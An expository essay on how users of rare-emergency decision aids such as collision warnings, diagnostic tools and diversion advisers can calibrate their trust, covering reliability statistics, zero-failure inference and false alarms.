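# Calibrating user trust in decision aids that are needed only in rare, critical circumstances

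## Decision aids for rare emergencies, and what calibrated trust means

A decision aid is a system that warns, diagnoses or recommends while a person makes the decision. Airliners carry aids that warn of collisions, hospitals use aids that flag possible tumours or sepsis, and researchers have built prototypes that help pilots choose an airport when a flight cannot reach its destination. Such aids matter most in critical cases, which are rare situations where following or ignoring the aid has grave consequences. All other use is routine, and users form most of their expectations of an aid during routine use. Trust calibration is the match between a user's trust and what the aid can do.

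Suppose an airline captain has flown for years with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) but has never had to act on it. According to *ACAS Safety Letter NOV* (2022), a safety bulletin, TCAS gives a traffic advisory 20 to 48 seconds before two aircraft are closest, so that the crew can prepare and look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, follows 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. The captain is told to climb just after an air traffic controller has told him to descend. He has perhaps half a minute to respond, and he has never seen TCAS prove right or wrong in an emergency.

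Two crews faced a conflict of this kind on 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft converged over Überlingen in southern Germany. According to Fear of Landing's *TCAS*, an aviation writer's account, the controller told the Tupolev to descend, and the captain had already begun to do so when TCAS advised a climb. The first officer pointed out the advisory. The Boeing's crew followed their own advisory to descend, and the two aircraft collided. All 69 people aboard the Tupolev and both people aboard the Boeing died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the American aviation regulator's summary.

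### Three kinds of aid

TCAS stays silent until a conflict arises. A pilot who flies with it for a year without an advisory learns that it does not give nuisance alerts, but very little else, because on an empty route a system that would miss a conflict is as silent as one that would catch it.

Diagnostic aids are different, since doctors use them every day. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that directs pathologists to regions of an image that might contain tumour, and a tool that computes a patient's risk of sepsis and sends an alert when it exceeds a threshold. Users of such aids see plenty of outputs and can check many of them. But most of those outputs concern patients whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly anyway, while the aid is valuable for the few she would not have. Over the months, she learns mainly that the aid agrees with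 her on easy cases, and little about how it performs on the patients for whom she needs it.

A diversion adviser, which helps a crew pick another airport after a technical failure or a medical emergency, may have no routine use. Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 from Crete to Hanover shows the need for one. Its landing gear did not fully retract, which raised fuel consumption. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried for Vienna, probably because Vienna suited the airline better, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway. Zhang, Storath and colleagues (2023) recount the case in *Resilience Through Appropriation* and report on interviews in which they showed mock-ups of an adviser to eight professional pilots. One pilot reported "four or five diversions in twelve years" and doubted that pilots would be open to a system they used only that rarely. Half of the pilots said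 that getting to know the system in normal flight would matter for relying on it in an emergency.

One of the mock-ups ran in normal flight, showing hints about weather and runways at the surrounding airports. Pilots could use it to learn the display and find out whether its data were current, but they would not learn whether its advice is reliable when a passenger has a heart attack and two airports are closed.

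### Trust and dependence

Most later work takes its vocabulary from a review by Lee and See (2004). *Trust in Automation* defines trust as the user's attitude that the aid will help when the situation is uncertain and the user has something to lose. Dependence is the behaviour that follows, in which the user acts on the aid's output or its silence. Many authors call this behaviour reliance, but researchers on warning systems use "reliance" only for taking no precautions while the aid is silent, and "compliance" for acting when it warns.

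Lee and See adopt a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't allow it, as when an operator trusts a system and intends to use it but lacks the time to switch it on.

People sometimes also depend on an aid they don't trust, because a rule requires them to. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) states that pilots must obey every resolution advisory immediately, even against an instruction from air traffic control. An observer who sees a captain climb in response to one therefore can't tell whether the captain trusts TCAS or distrusts it and is only following the rule.

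A pilot can also get the action wrong without any sign of distrust. Learmount, in *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, reports a near-collision involving an Airbus A319 climbing to 26,000 feet. The aid issued an "adjust vertical speed" advisory, which it gives when aircraft converge vertically at a high rate, and the pilot, apparently misunderstanding the instruction, climbed much faster. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), of the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, conclude from radar recordings that crews often fly resolution advisories incorrectly. These recordings measure dependence, but they cannot show how much of the incorrect flying comes from distrust, confusion or a controller's instructions.

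Überlingen is hard to interpret for the same reason. The captain had a controller's instruction before the collision advisory came, so his response may not show that he distrusted the warning. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators also found the international rules on responding to advisories ambiguous. Another FlightGlobal article quotes the investigators' view that the design of TCAS leaves a crew no procedure after a resolution advisory except to follow it. A pilot could have trusted TCAS fully and still have believed that the controller's instruction took priority.

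Lee and See name three bases for trust in an aid: performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). When a collision warning has been silent for years, its pilot has almost no performance to judge it by, so trust has to rest on process and purpose. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, add that people who have neither watched a machine work nor seen data about it commonly assume it is perfect, then lose that faith when they first see it make an error. Experts may be warier. One of the pilots who saw the diversion mock-ups said he found it hard to believe that such a system could ever cover everything.

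### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See call a user's trust in an aid calibrated when it matches the aid's capability. Trust that exceeds the aid's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust.

Two further terms describe how trust varies. Resolution is how finely trust changes as capability changes. It is poor if, for example, an aid goes from being nearly always right to being right half the time and the user's trust drops only a little. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or situation rather than to the aid as a whole. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, advises pilots always to follow the resolution advisory, but not to assume that the aircraft they see out of the window is the one on the TCAS display. A pilot who follows both parts of this advice trusts one function of the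 aid more than another, which Lee and See call functional specificity. Temporal specificity means that trust follows the aid's capability from moment to moment, including when a change of situation alters that capability.

Trust that does not match a system's capability can lead to misuse, which is relying on the system where that is not warranted, or disuse, which is rejecting a system that would have helped. Lee and See take both terms from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills, where some operators rejected the automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Miscalibrated trust is only part of the cause of misuse and disuse, as the A319 pilot's error suggests.

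Researchers have trouble measuring calibrated trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that calibrated trust and appropriate dependence are separate concepts, but studies measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the system's predictions. This count would treat a pilot who doubts the aid but follows it anyway as someone who trusts it.

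Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated can be misleading. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 users of AI systems in South Korea, each of whom rated a system of their own choice. Those who trusted their system more were also more inclined to say that their trust matched its performance (a standardised coefficient of 0.63), but overtrust would produce the same pattern. Rehman notes that the survey measured only perceived calibration, and that assessing actual calibration requires independent evidence of how the system performs. Such evidence is scarce for critical cases.

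In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) collected questionnaire scores from 711 people who had watched videos about facial recognition in policing and 227 who had watched one about biometric payment. They propose that a healthy level of trust is generally moderate to high, and that complete trust may be a warning sign. This usefully corrects the idea that more trust is always better. But a single score for a whole system cannot show whether users trust it in the situations where they should, which is most of the problem with rare emergencies.

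### Right on average, wrong when it matters

Suppose an aid has handled 1,000 cases, 10 of them critical. It was right in 950 of the 990 routine cases and none of the critical ones, so it was right 95% of the time, which is what its user expects. If capability means average reliability, this user falls exactly on the diagonal of Lee and See's graph, where trust matches capability. But the user follows the aid in all ten critical cases and is wrong each time.

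An aid with the opposite pattern is right in all 10 critical cases but in only 590 of the 990 routine ones, which makes it 60% accurate overall. The user expects 60% accuracy, believes their own judgement is better than that, and overrules the aid every time, including in the 10 critical cases. This is disuse, whereas the first user's error was misuse, but by the ordinary measure both users' trust is calibrated.

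These numbers are extreme, and nobody would knowingly install an aid that fails in every emergency. But milder numbers would give a weaker but similar result, because ten cases in a thousand can change the average by at most one percentage point.

Better resolution would not have helped either user, because both could follow every rise and fall in the aid's average and still be wrong in the same ten cases. They lack specificity. Lee and See's framework can account for this problem, since temporal specificity covers changes in capability that come with the situation. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of AI systems that explain their outputs, similarly defines calibration by whether trust and dependence track what the system can do under the conditions users encounter. It adds that helping users means getting them to recognise situations of high and low reliability and adapt,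 rather than shifting their average trust.

Users' trust should therefore match the aid's conditional reliability, which is the share of its outputs that are correct in one kind of situation, here the critical cases. Users need some idea of that share, which a record of routine use hardly reveals, and they need to recognize when a case is critical. The right action also depends on the consequences of being wrong. A pilot may be right to climb immediately on a collision warning that is true one time in three, because a needless climb does little harm compared with a collision.

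Pilots have a practical objection to weighing an aid's advice during an emergency. Seven of the eight whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed about diversions said they would have to be able to rely on the system before they would use it, and they did not want to ponder its correctness while making the decision. Asked how they would handle a system that might be unaware of some fact, one answered, "Then it occupies me more than making the decision myself." Yet five of the eight brought up the danger of relying on it too much, and six said they would double-check it. Interviews with eight pilots looking at mock-ups cannot settle the matter, but the pilots are surely right that the moment of decision is a bad time to judge the system. With TCAS the crew has between 15 and 35 seconds, so pilots have to form their trust in the aid's emergency advice beforehand.

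### Three errors an aid can make

An aid can fail in three ways, and each calls for a different kind of caution. It can miss an event, raise a false alarm, or give wrong advice about what to do.

Designers can influence which kinds of error users encounter. Zhang and colleagues describe how the tumour system's developers set its threshold for sensitivity, so that it would miss as little tumour as possible, rather than to maximise overall accuracy. Such a choice usually produces more false alarms, but a pathologist who finds no tumour in any of the flagged regions can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clean. She should therefore have high trust in what the system leaves unmarked and much less in any single flag.

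The main concern with a diversion adviser is wrong advice. The interviewers asked their pilots to imagine that the best-looking airport lay inside a new no-fly zone that the system had no data on. A pilot who followed the ranking there would make a commission error, which means following an aid's wrong advice. A pilot who failed to act because a collision warning missed the other aircraft would make an omission error. A false alarm may cause only a needless climb at the time, but it can do greater harm later if the pilot trusts the next warning less than they should.

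## What a record of routine use can show about rare cases

Routine use provides so little information about critical cases that even a user with a perfect memory and no biases would learn little about them. Real users face further difficulties, such as a tendency to underweight rare events they know only from experience.

### The arithmetic of the average

If p is the share of uses that are critical, then

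overall reliability = (1 − p) × routine reliability + p × critical reliability.

Suppose one use in a thousand is critical, and the aid is right in 99% of routine cases but only 60% of critical ones. Its overall reliability is 0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.60, or about 0.9896. Over 1,000 uses, a user would expect 10.4 errors instead of the 10 expected at 0.99, and couldn't detect the difference because chance alone often moves the count by three in either direction. Even a user who knew that the routine reliability was exactly 0.99 would need about 250,000 uses to distinguish the shortfall from chance.

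A more careful user would keep a separate tally of critical cases, but that tally may well be empty. The chance that 1,000 uses include no critical case is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Some users who do meet critical cases will see the aid get them all right, because it fails in only 40% of them. Altogether, about two users in three will finish their 1,000 uses without seeing the aid fail in a critical case.

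### What a clean record rules out

Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret a record with no failures. If an event has not happened in n trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* and credit it to the statistician Hanley. If the risk in each trial is r, the chance of n trials without the event is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest risk compatible with the record, allowing a 5% chance of error, is the r at which this chance equals 0.05. For n above 30, that r is close to 3/n.

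Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations based on the largest series, and 120 in 1,000 based on the smallest.

A user who has gone 1,000 uses without a critical failure can likewise conclude that such failures occur in at most about 3 uses per 1,000. But critical cases make up only 1 use in 1,000, so an aid that failed in all of them would still be within this bound. To be 95% confident that the aid handles at least 90% of critical cases, the user would need to see about 30 of them without a failure, which would take about 30,000 uses.

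The bound also applies only to cases like those in the record, because its derivation assumes each trial carries the same risk. A surgeon who has operated on 300 healthy adults without a death can put an upper limit of 1% on the risk for healthy adults, but can't use that record to set a limit for frail patients.

Some statisticians consider the rule too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several of these estimates, and proposes another formula. A better formula might give a more accurate estimate for healthy adults, but it would not help with frail patients.

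### Learning from a few critical cases

The user could instead start from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the aid's critical reliability, and update it with each critical case. With a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the expected reliability after n successes in n cases is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use this formula to ask how much a run of successful projects should raise confidence in a software development method. The formula gives the following results for critical cases.

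| Critical cases, all handled correctly | Expected critical reliability | Chance that it is below 0.60 | Chance that it is above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 60% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 36% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.86 | 5% | 47% |

If one use in a thousand is critical, a user needs about 5,000 uses to see five critical cases. Even if the aid handles all five correctly, the user should think it slightly more likely than not that it fails in over a tenth of critical cases. Routine successes don't enter this calculation, so a user who has seen a million correct routine cases and no critical ones should still estimate the aid's success rate in critical cases at 0.50.

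The exact figures depend on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, gives 0.75 after one success and 0.92 after five. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting recommendations when an event has not yet occurred, and advise putting all the available information into the prior. This seems right for decision aids, since no pilot thinks a certified collision warning is as likely to be useless as perfect. But if a pilot starts out 95% confident because regulators have tested the aid, that confidence comes from the tests, and years of uneventful flying add almost nothing to it.

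### From daily use to the emergency

The table treats routine and critical reliability as unrelated, which is too strict. An aid with a faulty sensor will probably do badly in both kinds of case, so routine success is some evidence that the aid will work in an emergency. The everyday argument "it works daily, so it will work in the emergency" has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The aid has been right in nearly all routine cases.
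2. The aid has not changed since then.
3. The emergency resembles the routine cases in whatever determines whether the aid is right.
4. Therefore the aid will probably be right in the emergency.

Users often can't check whether the aid was right. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a safety monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary, and an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. A pilot who climbs on a collision advisory and passes safely above the other aircraft faces the same problem. Salako and Muhammad also show that a log which counts errors without separating false alarms from misses can support dangerously optimistic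 conclusions, even when the analyst tries to use it cautiously. A user who remembers only that the aid is hardly ever wrong also fails to separate the two kinds of error.

A software update may also have changed the aid's behaviour without changing its display. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that each new version of a self-driving car's software needs some road testing of its own.

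The premise that emergencies resemble routine cases is the weakest of the three, because critical cases are often harder for the aid. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock name bad weather and complex surroundings as conditions in which autonomous vehicles might do worse than human drivers. Bad weather can cause an emergency and degrade the aid's sensors at the same time. A diagnostic aid trained on past patients will have had few examples of a rare disease. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are intrinsically harder than others, so even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same ones. Agreement between two aids in an emergency is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if their errors were independent.

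But critical cases can also be easier for the aid. A serious fire gives a smoke detector far more smoke to detect than a smouldering cable does, and a diversion adviser has a simple task when only one airport within reach is open. In cases like these the person may hardly need the aid, because the fire or the choice of airport is obvious. Other cases are hard for people but fairly easy for the aid. Two crews flying in cloud cannot see each other, but TCAS on each aircraft can detect the other by exchanging radio signals with it.

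The record of routine use would look the same whether an emergency is harder or easier for the aid than routine cases. To judge which it is, a user has to know something about how the aid works.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much a safe record in one context should count in another. In their example, a self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter will now drive there in summer, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as about 120 summer ones. This figure depends on the assessor being 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor has a reason for that confidence, since adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. When a user goes from routine use to an emergency, the share of adverse cases instead rises to 100%. Unless the user has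 reason to think emergencies are no harder for the aid, even counting 1,000 routine successes as 120 emergency ones is too generous.

More winter driving would not help much either. After 200 summer scenarios, 1,000 winter ones raised the worst-case confidence that the car met its target only from about 0.84 to 0.90, and the gain levelled off after that.

### Pooled records, near misses and simulation

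Users can pool their records. A thousand users with a thousand uses each will together encounter about 1,000 critical cases, enough to estimate a reliability of 0.60 in those cases to within about three percentage points. Pooling is the best solution when critical cases are rare for each user but fairly common across all users. Someone still has to identify the critical cases, establish whether the aid was right, and tell users its reliability in those cases separately from its average.

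When the event is rare across all users, pooling takes too long. The death rate on American roads is 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. The rule of three again gives this figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to test those rates.

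The safety researcher Peter Bishop calculated from the same report that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would settle the question for crashes. Replying on a mailing list in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Thomas (2016) added that this holds only if the cars drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human drivers. A million miles on dry suburban roads, even split among many cars, would not be evidence of reliability on icy mountain passes.

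Near misses are more frequent than accidents, and they may test the aid under conditions closer to an emergency than routine use does. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, discuss them as leading indicators, which are proxy measures of a system's future safety. They note that it is difficult to identify how such indicators relate to actual accidents. For example, a diversion adviser might do well whenever a crew considers diverting because of a minor fault, but badly when a serious fault and a storm occur together.

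In simulation, testers can choose the critical cases. If an aid handles 300 simulated emergencies without error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate in such emergencies. One user would need about 300,000 real uses to encounter 300 critical cases. Salako and Muhammad mention methods that generate rare, dangerous scenarios far more often than they occur on the road, but these typically need validated models or other detailed inputs. *Safety Case Templates* accepts that enough testing of a complete system may be feasible where the simulation is realistic. However, testers can only simulate emergencies they have thought of, and someone who did not foresee a new no-fly zone when designing a diversion adviser may not foresee it when testing one.

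Engineers sometimes test a system under more stress than it will meet in use. A bridge that holds under twice its expected load will almost certainly hold under ordinary traffic. This inference runs from hard cases to easy ones, but the user of an aid wants to infer from easy cases to hard ones. Littlewood and Strigini add that the engineers' inference works only if the system responds smoothly to some identifiable kind of stress, which software normally does not. Software tends to fail on particular combinations of events, which need not look extreme.

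### Demonstrating very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini were mainly concerned with requirements much stricter than 90% or 99% reliability. The requirement most often quoted for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight (10⁻⁹ per hour). Even at exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

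Suppose that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that an observer starts with no opinion about the rate. Littlewood and Strigini show that after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the system must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

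Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would expect to run a single copy for more than a million years before seeing a failure, or 10,000 copies side by side for 114 years.

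Many safety systems have to meet lower targets. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assessors from ever assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, demonstrating even this level requires about 30,000 demands without a failure. Testers might manage that in simulation, but no individual user will see 30,000 emergencies.

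Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second to 16 days for one that receives one input a month. A diversion adviser that crews consult a few times in a decade could qualify, but TCAS could not, because it monitors the surrounding traffic throughout a flight. Butler and Finelli warn, however, that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that testers must determine whether each answer was correct. Judging the answers may be the hardest part of testing a diversion adviser, since experienced pilots can disagree about the best airport.

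Eighteen years after their first article, Littlewood and Strigini found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing possible. The doubt was now whether the test set-up and the method for judging the answers could be trusted. They stood by their basic message but said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what could be demonstrated, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

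More recent work combines testing with other evidence. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the fact that software without faults will never fail, however long it runs. If f is the probability that the software is free of faults, and q is the probability that it fails on any given demand if it is faulty, the chance of surviving n demands is

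f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ.

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. An assessor who is 99% confident that the software has no faults can therefore be at least 99% confident that it will never fail. Test flights provide some protection in case it does have faults. Certifiers can then approve a small fleet for six months, count those months as further evidence and approve a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aircraft certification already works, but they proposed experiments to check the numbers.

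Bishop and colleagues apply similar reasoning to self-driving cars and ask only for confidence in a limited period ahead, which grows as safe driving accumulates. They also cite a calculation in which an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target needs 69 million miles instead of the 275 million. The reduction comes entirely from that prior confidence, which itself needs evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, a researcher in this line of work concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

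This kind of confidence is difficult to justify for many decision aids. Bishop and colleagues note that machine learning undermines the established methods of verifying software, and newer diagnostic aids often use it. Freedom from faults is also less reassuring in an aid that gives advice than in one that controls a valve. A diversion adviser, for example, can meet its specification fully and still recommend an airport that has just closed.

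## Why good warning systems still give many false alarms, and what that does to trust

A warning system can meet its specification and still be wrong most of the times it sounds, because the events it is meant to detect are rare. For example, an aid might detect 99% of critical events and give a false alarm on 5% of the occasions when nothing is wrong. If one occasion in 1,000 is critical, then 100,000 occasions include 100 critical ones, and the aid warns on 99 of them. It also gives 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900 occasions, so only about 2% of its 5,094 warnings are true.

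This share is the warning's predictive value, the probability that a warning is true, given that the aid has issued it. Bayes' theorem gives the general formula: the probability of an event given a warning is the probability of both together, divided by the probability of a warning. Let p be the base rate, d the share of critical events that the aid detects, and f its false alarm rate, the share of uneventful occasions on which it warns. True warnings then occur on a share dp of all occasions and false ones on a share f(1 − p), so

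predictive value = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

With p at 1 in 1,000 and d at 99%, the predictive value depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | Warnings in 100,000 occasions | True warnings | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,094 | 99 | 2% |
| 1% | 1,098 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 199 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 109 | 99 | 91% |

Even an aid that gives only one false alarm in 1,000 uneventful occasions is wrong in half its warnings. The aid in the first row is right on 95% of all occasions because it usually gives no warning when nothing is happening. Users who judge an aid by its overall record will therefore form a very different opinion of it from users who judge it by its warnings.

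In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this argument to warnings for car drivers. They argued that because collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of alarms would come before a real collision, even with the reliable, cheap radars and accurate detection algorithms already available for some types of crash.

Several warning systems in use give mostly false or nuisance alerts. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) report in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of the conflict alerts and 91% of the minimum safe altitude warnings at American en route control centres were nuisance alerts. They inferred these figures partly from how long alerts lasted and whether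 controllers responded, so the exact values are uncertain. In a West African study, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of upper-airspace traffic and judged 313 of them false. They attributed the false alerts partly to technical causes, so a low base rate does not fully explain them.

Meteorologists measure false alarms by the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be false (one minus the predictive value). It is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate, but the two can be very different: the aid in the table's first row has a false alarm rate of 5% and a false alarm ratio of 98%.

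Designers also accept extra false alarms so that a system misses fewer critical events, as the developers of the tumour system did. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) describes this as common in safety-related work, where engineers set thresholds so low that the slightest deviation from normal sets off an alarm.

### Compliance and reliance

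In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler treat compliance and reliance as two different responses to a warning system. A driver is complying if he brakes when the collision alarm sounds, and relying on it if he looks down at the radio because the alarm is silent.

Joachim Meyer, who introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance, argued that they should respond to different errors. Compliance should depend on the predictive value of warnings, which false alarms lower. Reliance should depend on the probability that nothing is wrong when the aid gives no warning, which misses lower.

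The first example shows that trust in the aid's warnings and trust in its silence are largely separate. With a 5% false alarm rate, about one silence in 95,000 is a missed critical event. Raising the false alarm rate to 50% would make the aid unbearable, but still only about one silence in 50,000 would be a missed event. If the false alarm rate stayed at 5% but the aid missed 10% of critical events rather than 1%, missed events would become ten times as common, while the share of warnings that were true would hardly change. An ideal user who suffered many false alarms would act more slowly on warnings but keep ignoring the instruments during silence.

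Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether real users behave this way. They had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups' aids were right on 60% of the 80 trials. One caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, while the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

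Misses affected only reliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). When it was silent, they watched the gauge, and their tracking got worse.

False alarms affected both. Students with the alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, longer than students with no aid (0.91 seconds), presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked poorly while the aid was silent. They could safely have ignored the gauge during those periods because the aid never missed anything, but they acted as though it might.

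Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The most likely seems to be that false alarms lower the user's opinion of the whole aid because they are obvious and annoying, whereas a miss may go unnoticed. In Lee and See's terms, the students' trust lacked functional specificity. The alarm-prone aid also interrupted the students far more often than the other aids did, which could have harmed their tracking without changing their trust.

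The gauge failed on half the trials, so the experiment can't show what happens when failures are rare. Experiments also disagree on whether the effect is one-way, since misses slightly reduced compliance too in at least one of them. But if false alarms do reduce reliance, they create a problem that designers easily overlook, because users spend attention guarding against misses that the aid hardly ever makes.

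### When a warning deserves a response

Whether a user should obey a warning depends on the stakes as well as on how often such warnings are true. Let V be the predictive value, c the cost of a needless response, and L the loss that a response prevents when the warning is true, after subtracting the cost of the response itself. Responding to every warning wastes (1 − V)c per warning on average, and ignoring every warning loses VL. Responding is better when VL is larger than (1 − V)c, which rearranges to

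V > c / (c + L).

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless climb, a pilot should climb whenever the chance of collision is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A warning that is true 2% of the time is about twenty times over that threshold, so the pilot should obey it every time. If missing a real fault is only ten times as bad as a needless diversion, as it might be when the fault is minor and the diversion expensive, the threshold is about 9%, and the crew should not divert on a 2% warning alone. In general, people should act on a 2% warning when the loss it could prevent is more than about 50 times as bad as a needless response.

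A user can judge the aid's accuracy correctly and still respond wrongly. Someone who has learned that 49 warnings in 50 are false may conclude that the next one isn't worth responding to. They have correctly estimated how likely it is to be false, but ignored how much they could lose if it is real. Better calibration would not help them, because they already know how often its warnings are right.

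Lim and colleagues cite some evidence of a related mistake. In experiments by James Bliss, people responded to alarms roughly in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. If each warning had a 2% chance of being true, a user who did this would respond to one in 50, and would act on only about two of the 99 true warnings in the first example. Responding to some warnings at random is never better than the best fixed policy. The user should respond to every warning if the chance of danger is above the threshold and to none if it is below, unless something else distinguishes one warning from another.

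The same inequality applies to the designer. If a response is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 0.1%, the aid should warn whenever its evidence puts the chance above that level, and most of its warnings will be false. Better sensors would reduce false alarms without withholding warnings that users ought to act on. Raising the alarm threshold until half the warnings were true would also reduce false alarms, but it would withhold some of those warnings. A high false alarm ratio is therefore weak evidence that an aid is bad.

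The formula leaves out two things. Users usually have evidence of their own, and V should be the predictive value given that evidence. A driver who hears a collision alarm and can see an empty road ahead has good reason to think this alarm is less likely than average to be true. Also, c can change from one warning to the next. A nurse who answers an alarm leaves another patient, so each needless response does more harm when there are many alarms. If alarms are frequent enough, ignoring some may be the best the nurse can do.

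People also underuse aids when neither rare events nor unequal stakes can explain it. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, 80 students in Tel Aviv sorted images of products, half of them faulty. They gained ten points for each correct decision and lost ten for each wrong one. The task was designed so that a student working alone would be right about 80% of the time. Students with an aid that was right 90% of the time didn't follow it enough, and they trusted it about as much as they trusted themselves. They used it more when they were told after each decision whether they had been right. Other students used an aid that was right only 70% of the time, which was worse than their own performance, and feedback did not stop them.

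### Evidence for and against a cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a weaker or slower response to true warnings caused by earlier false ones. Many laboratory studies have found it, including the one with the gauge. But students in a laboratory receive dozens of false alarms in an hour, and nothing happens to them if they ignore a true one. Tornado warnings are a harder test because they are rare and mostly false, and ignoring one can be fatal.

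Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

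This is strong evidence that something about these areas makes tornadoes deadlier, but weaker evidence that residents were ignoring warnings, because the data include casualties but not what people did. Places where tornadoes are hard to predict might also differ in ways the regression did not capture.

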